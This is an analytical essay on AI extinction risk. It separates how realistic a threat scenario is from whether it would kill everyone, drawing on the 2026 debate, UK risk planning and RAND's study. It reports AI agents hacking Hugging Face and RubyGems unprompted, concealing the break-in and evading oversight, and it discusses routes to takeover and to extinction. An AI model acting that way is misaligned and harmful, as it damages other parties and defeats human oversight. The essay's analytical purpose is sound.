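# Realistic threats and certainly fatal threats in assessing the risk from advanced AI

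## Two questions to ask of any AI threat

People who assess threats from advanced artificial intelligence ask whether each threat could really happen and whether it would kill everyone if it did. These questions can have different answers, since a plausible threat may leave most of humanity alive and one that would kill everyone may be implausible. Public debate about AI often confuses the two questions, as in a dispute that began in September 2026.

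On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Superintelligence, which does not exist today, means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including military planning and designing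 viruses.

The second half of Hubinger's reply spread less widely. In it, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. By the middle of the month, Coxon's original post had more than 170 million views, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

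Reporters then asked how AI would kill everyone. The Wall Street Journal published an explainer, which Mint reprinted as *How would AI actually kill us all?* GDN Online noted that Hubinger had not spelled out a mechanism. Coxon admitted later in the month that he found specific scenarios very difficult to convey, as Gulf News reported in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. When an American public radio host asked the question, Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, answered with a recording of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said that once AI systems are smart enough and control enough data centres, factories and weapons, nobody can recover from a loss of control. That explains how people would lose power but not how they would die. Huo mentioned the deaths afterwards, in a summary in which AI agents secretly seize resources and then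 wipe out humanity because it is in the way.

### What people meant by "doom"

AI researchers call their estimates of disaster "p(doom)", for "probability of doom", but the term has no agreed meaning. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explained that some people use it to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

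The September statements varied in the same way. Hubinger wrote unambiguously of killing "all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The parenthesis matters because someone can consider an outcome as bad as extinction without thinking that it kills everyone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) left the parenthesis out. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment. Axios quoted him in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) as saying that "most people could die" in that case, which presents the deaths as a possibility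 and leaves some survivors.

The headline numbers have the same problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The site's later explainer gave his estimate as 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had presented the same range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". Only this last phrase specifies extinction, and it is the journalists' interpretation. Axios also presents the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as a chance of extinction, though Hinton has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". The highest estimate here is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99%. Unless Yampolskiy and Hubinger are estimating the chance of the same outcome, the difference between their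 figures does not measure how much they disagree.

Surveys have the same problem. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", in Nolan's paraphrase. The typical answer was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. The second answer should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause such an outcome. Differences of a few percentage points in figures like these probably mean little.

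Some participants complained about the vocabulary. In the Axios interview *Scoop* (2026), Coxon called the word "doom" "kind of silly" and spoke of potential human extinction instead. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected that people talk about existential risks "when they mean very different things", and credited Hubinger with at least being clear. Lambert thought complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but considered AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, well worth debating, so a single p(doom) would capture only part of his view.

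### The terms

A *threat scenario* describes a chain of events by which AI leads to a stated harm. For example, a terrorist group uses an AI model to make a virus more contagious, produces it and releases it in several cities. A critic can examine each step. "AI is dangerous" is not a threat scenario because it describes no events to examine.

A *catastrophe* is harm on a very large scale that humanity may survive. Writers set different thresholds. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set theirs at harm affecting roughly 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people today), with recovery still possible. Because they count everyone affected, not just the dead, mass unemployment could qualify as well as plague. One of their historical examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed between 50 and 100 million people.

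*Extinction* is the death of every human being. The same virus would cause it if it reached and killed even the last isolated islander. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Grey and Segerie's examples include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, which might have billions of living subjects. An existential catastrophe therefore need not be an extinction, and writers dispute which other outcomes count. The collapse of civilisation, one of the meanings of "doom", is a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuild, but it is existential only if they never can.

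*Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not people die. It could happen peacefully, for instance if governments and firms handed one decision after another to AI systems until no one could take them back. An *AI takeover* is a more abrupt event in which AI systems seize effectively all power, against their developers' intentions. Copies of one model might gain control of the data centres, factories and weapons on Kokotajlo's list and defeat every attempt to shut them down. A takeover disempowers people by definition, but it doesn't necessarily kill them.

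### Misalignment and misuse

Most threat scenarios start in one of two ways. The first is *misuse*, in which a person or group with a harmful aim uses an AI system that does what they ask. Misuse is hard to police partly because the same work can have both harmful and legitimate uses. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. Gulf News reported that the company acknowledged such work could be used for vaccine development as well as for an attack.

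In *misalignment*, an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. Or they may specify it well, but the system may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing and the wrong behaviour only in use. Either way, subgoals increase the danger. Staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any purpose, so a capable system could come into conflict with people without any ill will towards them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and converts the Earth into paper clip factories.

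A real case occurred on a far smaller scale before Coxon resigned. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. According to Huo, transcripts indicate that the agents understood that people did not want this and did it anyway.

The two starting points can combine. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately release an AI system built to preserve itself, turning a misuse scenario into a loss-of-control scenario. Grey and Segerie add a third category, systemic risk, for harms that no person or machine aims at, such as a slow slide into dependence on AI. Still, the division is useful because the two kinds of scenario tend to become hard to believe at different points. A misuse scenario can begin with a malicious person and a model not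 much better than today's, while the misalignment scenarios that Hubinger and Coxon fear begin with a superintelligence.

### The two questions

The first question is how likely a threat scenario S is to happen, or P(S). The second is how likely everyone is to die if S happens, or P(E|S), where E is the death of every human being and the bar means "given". P(E|S) is the scenario's *conditional lethality*.

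"Realistic" answers the first question. A *realistic threat* is a threat scenario whose steps are all credible, either on present evidence or on stated and defensible assumptions about future systems. "Plausible" means the same. A realistic threat need not be likely. "Certainly fatal" answers the second question. A *certainly fatal threat* is a scenario that would leave no human alive if it happened, so P(E|S) is one or very near one. It need not be likely or even realistic.

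Amodei warned, also in September 2026, that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do billions of dollars' worth of damage. Some experts call the idea far-fetched, so P(S) is in dispute. P(E|S) is hardly disputed, because attacks on electrical grids and water systems would kill people, but others would survive. In a second scenario, a superintelligence has already seized all power and sets out to kill every person. P(E|S) is then presumably close to one, and the dispute is over whether anything of the kind will ever happen.

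Careful writers sometimes address only one of the two questions. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, investigated how AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and that they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They were therefore studying the second question and assuming the attempt. Bengio and colleagues distinguish how severe a catastrophe would be from how likely it is, and they consider the likelihood very hard to determine. Severity in their sense is broader than P(E|S), since an event can be extremely severe and still leave many people alive.

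Hubinger's 10% is an overall probability of extinction within ten years by any route, so it combines the chance of each scenario with that scenario's lethality. The same figure would fit a single scenario that has a one in ten chance of happening and leaves no survivors, or one that has an even chance of happening and kills everyone one time in five. These two cases call for very different preparations, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone which of them Hubinger has in mind.

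Headlines also tend to blur the distinction between a threat that is certain to kill if it happens and one that is certain to happen. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, and the subtitle identifies "it" as superhuman AI. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book's title implies that P(E|S) is at or near one, where S is the building of such an AI, but leaves P(S) open. A reader who accepted it could still expect to live if they also believed that governments would prevent the building. The Greek site Insider.gr ran the headline *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, "AI will kill all humans", above an article that gave the probability as more than 10%. President Trump dismissed as a hoax the claim that AI "is going to take over the World", although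 Coxon had written "could".

The computer scientist Cal Newport changed the claim in another way. Newport's headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, turned an estimate of risk into a threat, and "all humans" into "billions", which allows for survivors. Newport thinks that AI agents built on today's language models will not become superintelligent by themselves, but that they will do serious harm if companies keep giving them powerful tools and little supervision. In the terms above, Newport considers the threat realistic but not certainly fatal. The Tom's Hardware headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, was closer to Hubinger's claim, but it combined a probability with "could". Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone, and the chance that it could is different and presumably larger.

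## What makes a threat realistic

The claim that AI could kill everyone may mean only that the idea contains no contradiction. Philosophers call this *logical possibility*, and even an AI that switches off gravity is possible in this sense. *Physical possibility* also requires that the event break no law of nature. Bostrom's paper clip machine is probably physically possible, since it only rearranges matter, though nobody knows how to build one. A threat is realistic only if each of its steps is also credible on present evidence or on a stated assumption.

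A realistic threat can still be improbable. Suppose a threat has five steps, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one has happened. Each step is plausible, but the chance of all five is one in 32, or about 3%. People insure their houses on the same reasoning, since they know how a house could burn down even though most never do.

### How risk planners draw the line

Governments cannot prepare for everything that is physically possible, so their planners need a rule for what to leave out. For each danger in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), Britain's main public list of dangers, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Officials exclude these extremes because preparing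 for the most extreme version of every danger would cost far too much. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition of the register, gives the aim as "proportionate planning".

Internal guidance in the papers of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required each scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on appropriate background information. It also listed obstacles to assessing a risk, including a lack of evidence and a description so specific that parts of the assessment became impossible.

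In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), officials first draft a scenario for each health threat, discarding implausible variations, and only then assess how likely it is within five years and how much harm it would do. A plausible scenario can still receive a very low probability. The UK government describes every risk in the 2026 register as realistic, but the lowest of the register's five likelihood bands covers probabilities below 0.2%.

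The exclusion matters a great deal for extinction, which is the most extreme outcome of almost any risk. One scenario in the register is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. Officials put its likelihood at 5% to 25% over five years and assume that half the population falls ill, though they acknowledge the share could be higher. They don't plan for a version in which everyone catches the disease and nobody recovers. Because this method leaves out the most extreme outcomes, the absence of certainly fatal threats from such a register is weak evidence that none exists.

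Nuclear regulators draw a similar line. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) definition *Design-basis accident*, every plant must withstand certain imagined accidents without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they seemed too unlikely. Engineers still analyse these sequences to find out how much a design can withstand. *Plausible accidents*, an older NRC glossary entry, defines a plausible accident as one that meets "a probability test", which the NRC considers less demanding than the design-basis test. "Plausible" therefore depends on a number in the American glossary and on expert judgement in the British register. In both systems, an event left out of the plans may still be possible.

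### Five questions about an AI scenario

An AI scenario usually combines familiar dangers, such as disease or sabotage, with a machine whose abilities are uncertain and changing. An assessor can examine such a scenario by asking five questions.

1. Capability: can an AI system do what the scenario requires, and do it reliably enough? One success in a hundred attempts may suffice for a hacker who can try again, but not for a plot that fails if anyone notices it.
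2. Physical means: how does the output of a computer come to injure people? The AI system needs equipment it can control, or people who will act for it.
3. Actor or goal: who wants the harm, or what goal would lead the AI system to cause it? Misuse requires a malicious person, while misalignment requires a goal that conflicts with human survival or safety.
4. Time: would the harm be done before people noticed and responded?
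5. Safeguards: what protections stand in the way, and why would each of them fail?

If evidence about existing systems supports all five answers, the threat is realistic today. If any answer depends on a better system than any that exists, the threat is realistic only if AI reaches that level, which the assessor has to specify. "A model that can guide an untrained person through specialist laboratory work" is specific enough, because researchers could check whether a model meets that description. "A sufficiently advanced AI" is too vague, because any system that failed could be called not advanced enough. If any answer has neither evidence nor a defensible assumption behind it, the threat is not realistic, however credible the other four are.

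### Cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks are realistic today, because AI agents have already broken into companies' computer systems. The UK government notes in its guide that AI can launch attacks automatically, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people attempt them. There are also many potential attackers, since criminals and hostile states were attacking computer systems long before they had AI.

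Some of the best evidence of capability comes from attacks that nobody ordered. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much larger than the company first disclosed. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, about 1,200 agents planned it, and then tried to cover it up, on secret message boards they had built for themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one case. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. The researchers who discovered that attack said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

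In these incidents, the agents also had weeks to act before outsiders could respond. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post marking a year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the hacking of other companies to July. OpenAI told the public at the end of July, and the full scale emerged only in late August. The three campaign against building superintelligence, but the dates do not depend on their views.

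A cyberattack can injure people through the equipment that computers already control. The 2026 register includes a new scenario in which an attacker installs destructive software on the systems that run a water company's equipment, and the company loses control of its supply. Recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5% to 25%, which it labels "highly unlikely", and a "moderate" impact. Another cyberattack with the same rating could kill up to 200 people. AI makes the water attack easier to attempt, though an attacker could carry it out without AI.

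Larger versions of a threat require more assumptions. An explainer in Hindustan Times describes cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems that lead to a breakdown of social order. A voltage surge did cause a large power cut across Spain and Portugal in 2025, but to bring down a society, attackers would have to disable many systems at once and keep them disabled while engineers worked to restore them. Nothing the agents did in the summer of 2026 shows that they could do this.

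### Pandemics

A pandemic is a realistic threat, given the figure for disease X. It is still unclear what AI adds to that threat, and in particular whether it would enable someone to start a pandemic who could not have done so without it.

There have been people who might want to use AI to kill large numbers of people. Grace Huckins, who reports on AI for MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In a discussion that Halk TV published in Turkish as *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, Huckins asks what the cult would have done with a tool for making a pathogen deadlier than Ebola and more contagious than measles.

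The evidence on capability and physical means is harder to interpret. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, describes one experiment in *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, which the Australian Computer Society republished from The Conversation. Researchers at Stanford University used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to create 16 new viruses. They sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which returned the viruses in test tubes. The experiment cost at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. Walsh does not say whether any of the viruses could infect people. The experiment shows that AI can help design a working virus and that a customer can pay a laboratory to make it.

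We can infer much less from this about non-experts. The relevant measure for them is *uplift*, the difference between what people can do with an AI model and what the same people could do with textbooks and a search engine. The Stanford team consisted of university researchers, who knew what to ask for and how to tell whether they had it. The request that Anthropic blocked, for help with making chikungunya more harmful, concerned a research proposal, so the sender was probably not a beginner either. Even a model that answered every biology question correctly might not give a novice the practical skill to carry out the work. The scenario therefore needs only a modest assumption about what AI contributes if the user is a trained biologist, but for a novice it needs the assumption that a model can make up for years of training.

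The Indian magazine Business Today, summarising the MIT Technology Review discussion, points out that defenders may have to guard against many possible attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. But the AI company and the laboratory that makes the virus can each refuse. An attack of the Stanford kind would have to get past both, unless the attackers had an unprotected model and a laboratory of their own.

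Walsh offers the reassurance that viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, while very deadly ones tend to kill their hosts before they can spread. There are exceptions, such as smallpox. The tendency also affects only how many people would die, not whether an attack could happen. Covid-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, and an attack on that scale would still be a catastrophe.

### Loss of control

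The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The assessment appeared before the summer's incidents, which involved several of the abilities on this list. OpenAI's agents hid their actions and evaded oversight, at least for a while, and gained access to other companies' systems. Their planning was well coordinated but, in The Nation's account, not superhuman. There is less evidence that they could resist being shut down. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a succession of agent "civilizations" that started, ended and started again over the summer, which suggests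 that none could keep itself running.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This describes how far AI has come, not how likely a takeover is, and the rest of the way may be harder. Cotra also warned that future swarms could hide their activity better, so there may be no equally clear warning before it is too late. Huckins supports this concern by pointing out that OpenAI's newest agents reveal less of their chain of thought, the text in which an agent works out what to do, than earlier ones did. Developers can check that text for signs of bad behaviour.

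Loss of control is therefore realistic only if systems improve beyond those involved in these incidents. The required improvement looks smaller than it did at the start of 2026, and the abilities on the list are specific enough to test.

### Two attempts to sort the scenarios

In September 2026 Walsh ranked five scenarios for human extinction from the least to the most probable. The ACS version and the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* list them in the same order, but the first numbers them from five to one and the second from one to five. Walsh gives a reason for reassurance about each of the four least probable scenarios. Some of these reasons concern whether the scenario would happen, and others whether it would kill everyone.

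| Scenario, least probable first | Walsh's reason for reassurance | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A method that humans cannot imagine | Superintelligence is perhaps still some distance away | Likelihood |
| Conversion of the planet into paper clips | Permits, courts and protesters would stand in the way | Likelihood |
| An engineered virus | Viruses that spread easily are usually less deadly | Lethality |
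| A nuclear war that AI helps to start | Stockpiles have fallen, though they could perhaps still kill half of humanity | Mostly lethality |
| Social breakdown that AI hastens | None | |

Walsh uses the paper clip example to argue that intelligence is not the same as power, because the world is full of practical obstacles. An AI trying to build factories everywhere would need planning permission, and activists would block the bulldozers. This is a fair objection about physical means, and many extinction scenarios pass over it too quickly. But it assumes that the AI would work in the open and obey the law, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not do.

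The scenario at the top of the ranking has the opposite weakness. AI destroys jobs, spreads misinformation, divides politics and replaces human relationships with artificial ones, until society breaks and slowly loses the ability to support human life. The early steps are easy to believe, but the last one, from a broken society to human extinction, gets a single sentence and no mechanism. Walsh therefore has good reason to rank this scenario first as a catastrophe, but not as a cause of extinction.

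Walsh also says that the list runs from the vaguest scenario to the most precise, as if vaguer threats were less likely. A vague threat is hard to assess but may still be likely, and adding detail to a scenario can only reduce the chance that it happens exactly as described.

Two journalists at MIT Technology Review disagreed more directly when they answered readers' questions that month, in an exchange carried by the magazine's Japanese edition. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, accepted that AI might kill some people and said that a swarm of agents attacking critical infrastructure seemed less far-fetched than it once had. Heaven thought a new pathogen or an economic collapse possible but less likely. But Heaven said that AI could not kill everyone, and that stories in which it does have no connection with what the technology can do or where it is heading.

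Huckins also considered extinction unlikely but would not rule it out. The people who have warned about it for years have made uncomfortably accurate predictions about AI's abilities and the difficulty of alignment. Huckins concluded that their darkest predictions deserve serious attention, but not that they will come true.

Heaven and Huckins agree that today's systems cannot kill everyone, but they differ over what to infer about later ones. Heaven's claim about where the technology is heading is itself a forecast, and the summer's incidents had already made one of the scenarios on Heaven's list more credible. Huckins's argument also has a gap. Someone could be right that AI will become capable and hard to control but wrong about what it would then do to people, which depends on its goals and physical means as well as its intelligence.

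### Where the standard can go wrong

A standard that relies on evidence favours dangers that have happened before. Officials can include disease X without knowing the pathogen because they know roughly what to expect from earlier pandemics. An AI takeover has no such history. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The UK government defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and officials assess them by a separate method. The guide to the 2026 edition still classes AI as chronic and does not list loss of control among the new risks. This category suits a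 slow growth of dependence on AI much better than a sudden takeover.

In March 2011 the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan withstood an earthquake stronger than its designers had allowed for, but the tsunami that followed came over the seawall and led to a meltdown. Regulators needed to ask what would happen if such a wave came, even if they judged it too unlikely to plan for. An NRC task force later recommended explicit requirements for accidents beyond the design basis.

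The opposite mistake is to treat a threat as realistic because nobody can prove that it won't happen. The five questions guard against this because each step needs a reason. Where there is no precedent, the assumption used instead must be stated explicitly, and enormous potential harm is not enough to justify it.

The risk from AI also changes faster than most. The UK government assesses malicious threats over two years instead of five because they can change quickly, and even two years is a long time for AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that in 2025 ordinary programmers were beginning to notice agents that could complete software tasks lasting hours. By March 2026, they write, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state, and by July agents were breaking into companies. Someone who called such break-ins unrealistic in the summer of 2025 may have judged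 the existing systems correctly and still have been wrong about what would happen within a year.

A judgement that a threat is realistic therefore needs a date and a description of the AI systems it covers. Of the five answers, the one on capability is likely to go out of date first, since a company can release a new model overnight. Laboratories, power stations and weapons change more slowly, so a scenario that is unrealistic because the AI lacks the physical means may remain so through several generations of models, unless those models can persuade or pay people to supply those means.

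## What it would take to kill everyone

A scenario's conditional lethality, P(E|S), is the chance that it would kill everyone if it happened, which is different from the share of people it would kill. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise kill half of humanity. Its conditional lethality is 1%, although at least four billion people would die either way.

Extinction therefore needs a separate argument. People are numerous, they live in almost every climate, and some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even if a disaster devastated the world's institutions, some further mechanism would be needed to eliminate the survivors. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the process, why no group would escape it and why no survivors would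 adapt, and each explanation needs its own evidence.

Many accounts of AI catastrophe end with some people still alive. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction. But they define omnicide as the killing of "all or almost all" humans, and their stories tend to end at "almost all". In one, robots dominate the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve. In another, automated armies respond to each other's attacks until a world war kills nearly everyone. In a third, a robotics company fighting its own government releases lethal pathogens, and most people die within months, but the company has a vaccine for its employees, so some people survive. If "almost all" means 99.9%, the number of survivors would be about the population of New York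 City.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, list the ways a catastrophe could reach those who remain. It could be everywhere people can live, like a toxin dispersed through the whole atmosphere. People could spread it, as they spread a disease, though it would then have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples. Or someone, human or machine, could deliberately search for every survivor. The three authors consider it too unlikely that a disaster would reach everyone by chance. A catastrophe could also end the species indirectly, by making it impossible to grow food or destroying some ability that survivors need in the long run.

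They express the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. If S is the global catastrophe, P(E|S) is e. If S is only the initial catastrophe, P(E|S) is g × e. With g at 20% and e at 5%, the same danger has a conditional lethality of 5% on one description and 1% on the other. A figure for conditional lethality therefore means little until the reader knows which events S includes.

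### How many survivors would be enough

The world has about 8.2 billion people. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000 alive. Vermeer uses this example in Scientific American and adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
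| 99.99999% | 820 |

The expected number of survivors falls below one only when the share killed reaches 99.99999999%.

The share of people a disease kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of those infected who die. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 8.2 million people alive if one person in a thousand escaped infection.

It also matters where the survivors are. If 820,000 people around the world survived at random, a city of a million would have about 100 of them, and they would have to find food and one another. An island of 5,000 people that the disease never reached would still have its families, farms and boats.

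A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population that has a chosen probability of persisting for a chosen period. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* describes a widely used rule of thumb that an effective population of 50 prevents harmful inbreeding in the short term and one of 500 is enough for the long term. The *effective population* is roughly the number of individuals who contribute genes to the next generation. Across 102 species, it averaged about a tenth of the minimum viable population, so an effective population of 500 corresponds to about 5,000 individuals. Another estimate, based on 102 vertebrate populations, gave an average minimum viable population of 7,316 adults. Some biologists want to double the rule of thumb to 100 and 1,000, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*,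 a study of otters in England and Wales. Others think the original numbers are sufficient.

Estimates specifically for people can be much lower. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) compared the hours that a group of settlers on Mars could work with the hours they would need for farming, industry, building and raising children. The smallest group that could manage was 110. Other researchers had earlier simulated reproduction over many generations and put the minimum at 98. Salotti calls 110 a rough estimate and warns that infertility, accidents or fighting could destroy so small a society. Survivors of a catastrophe on Earth would have air to breathe but, unlike settlers, would not have been chosen or trained for the task. Vermeer's few thousand is a reasonable figure between these extremes, though no one can be confident of it.

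A population below the minimum is in danger but not yet extinct. Some researchers ignore the difference for convenience. *Living on the edge*, a study of how the Neanderthals disappeared, counts a simulated population as extinct once it falls below 5,000. A forecasting tournament on threats to humanity used the same threshold for people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to calculate the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic would cause extinction if one occurred. The chance is 0.2% based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 3.9% based on those of experts on the subject. By either group's forecasts, such a pandemic would almost certainly leave at least 5,000 people alive.

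### The RAND study

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer, a physical scientist, wrote it with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, and describes the team as a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Lathrop had worked on AI and Moon on nuclear war for RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risks (2024).

They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat" to humanity, because people are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but it can't be proven by ruling out scenarios, because the next one might be convincing. The team examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate.

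The RAND team concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, the fallout and the resulting cold would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the team thought AI might cause a nuclear war: a government could give it a part in nuclear decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of nuclear systems without authorisation. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

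They were less reassuring about pathogens. They judged that designed pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help them spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not rule it out.

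The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though The Sociable also quotes it as admitting that the role of AI is unclear. It would be difficult to produce that much gas without anyone noticing and stopping it.

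Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and conceal its actions for long enough to succeed.
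4. It would have to keep working without human maintainers, because it would need to deal with the survivors after society had collapsed.

The fourth capability is the clearest obstacle for present systems. Data centres need electricity and repairs, so an AI that killed the people who supply these would soon stop running. Still, Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already building more autonomous systems and have observed some capacity for deception.

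The first requirement is more doubtful. Vermeer argues that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, because people would intervene unless the AI deliberately hid what it was doing. But ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, describes how an AI indifferent to human survival might alter the environment for some other purpose and kill everyone as a side effect. Vermeer's argument applies only while people can still intervene. An AI that had already defeated all resistance could change the atmosphere openly, without wanting anyone to die.

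The report also considers combinations of methods, in which one would kill people who had survived another. The failure of each method alone is therefore less reassuring. A collapsed society would also be less able to withstand the next natural disaster, so a population large enough to recover might still die out later.

### Other research on the same dangers

Research on nuclear war broadly supports RAND's conclusion about extinction, although scientists disagree about how many people would die. In a *nuclear winter*, smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and dims the sunlight for years, so crops fail over much of the world. Xia and colleagues, cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than two billion. Even the larger toll would leave around three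 billion survivors. Reisner and colleagues expect fires to produce and spread less soot, with less severe results.

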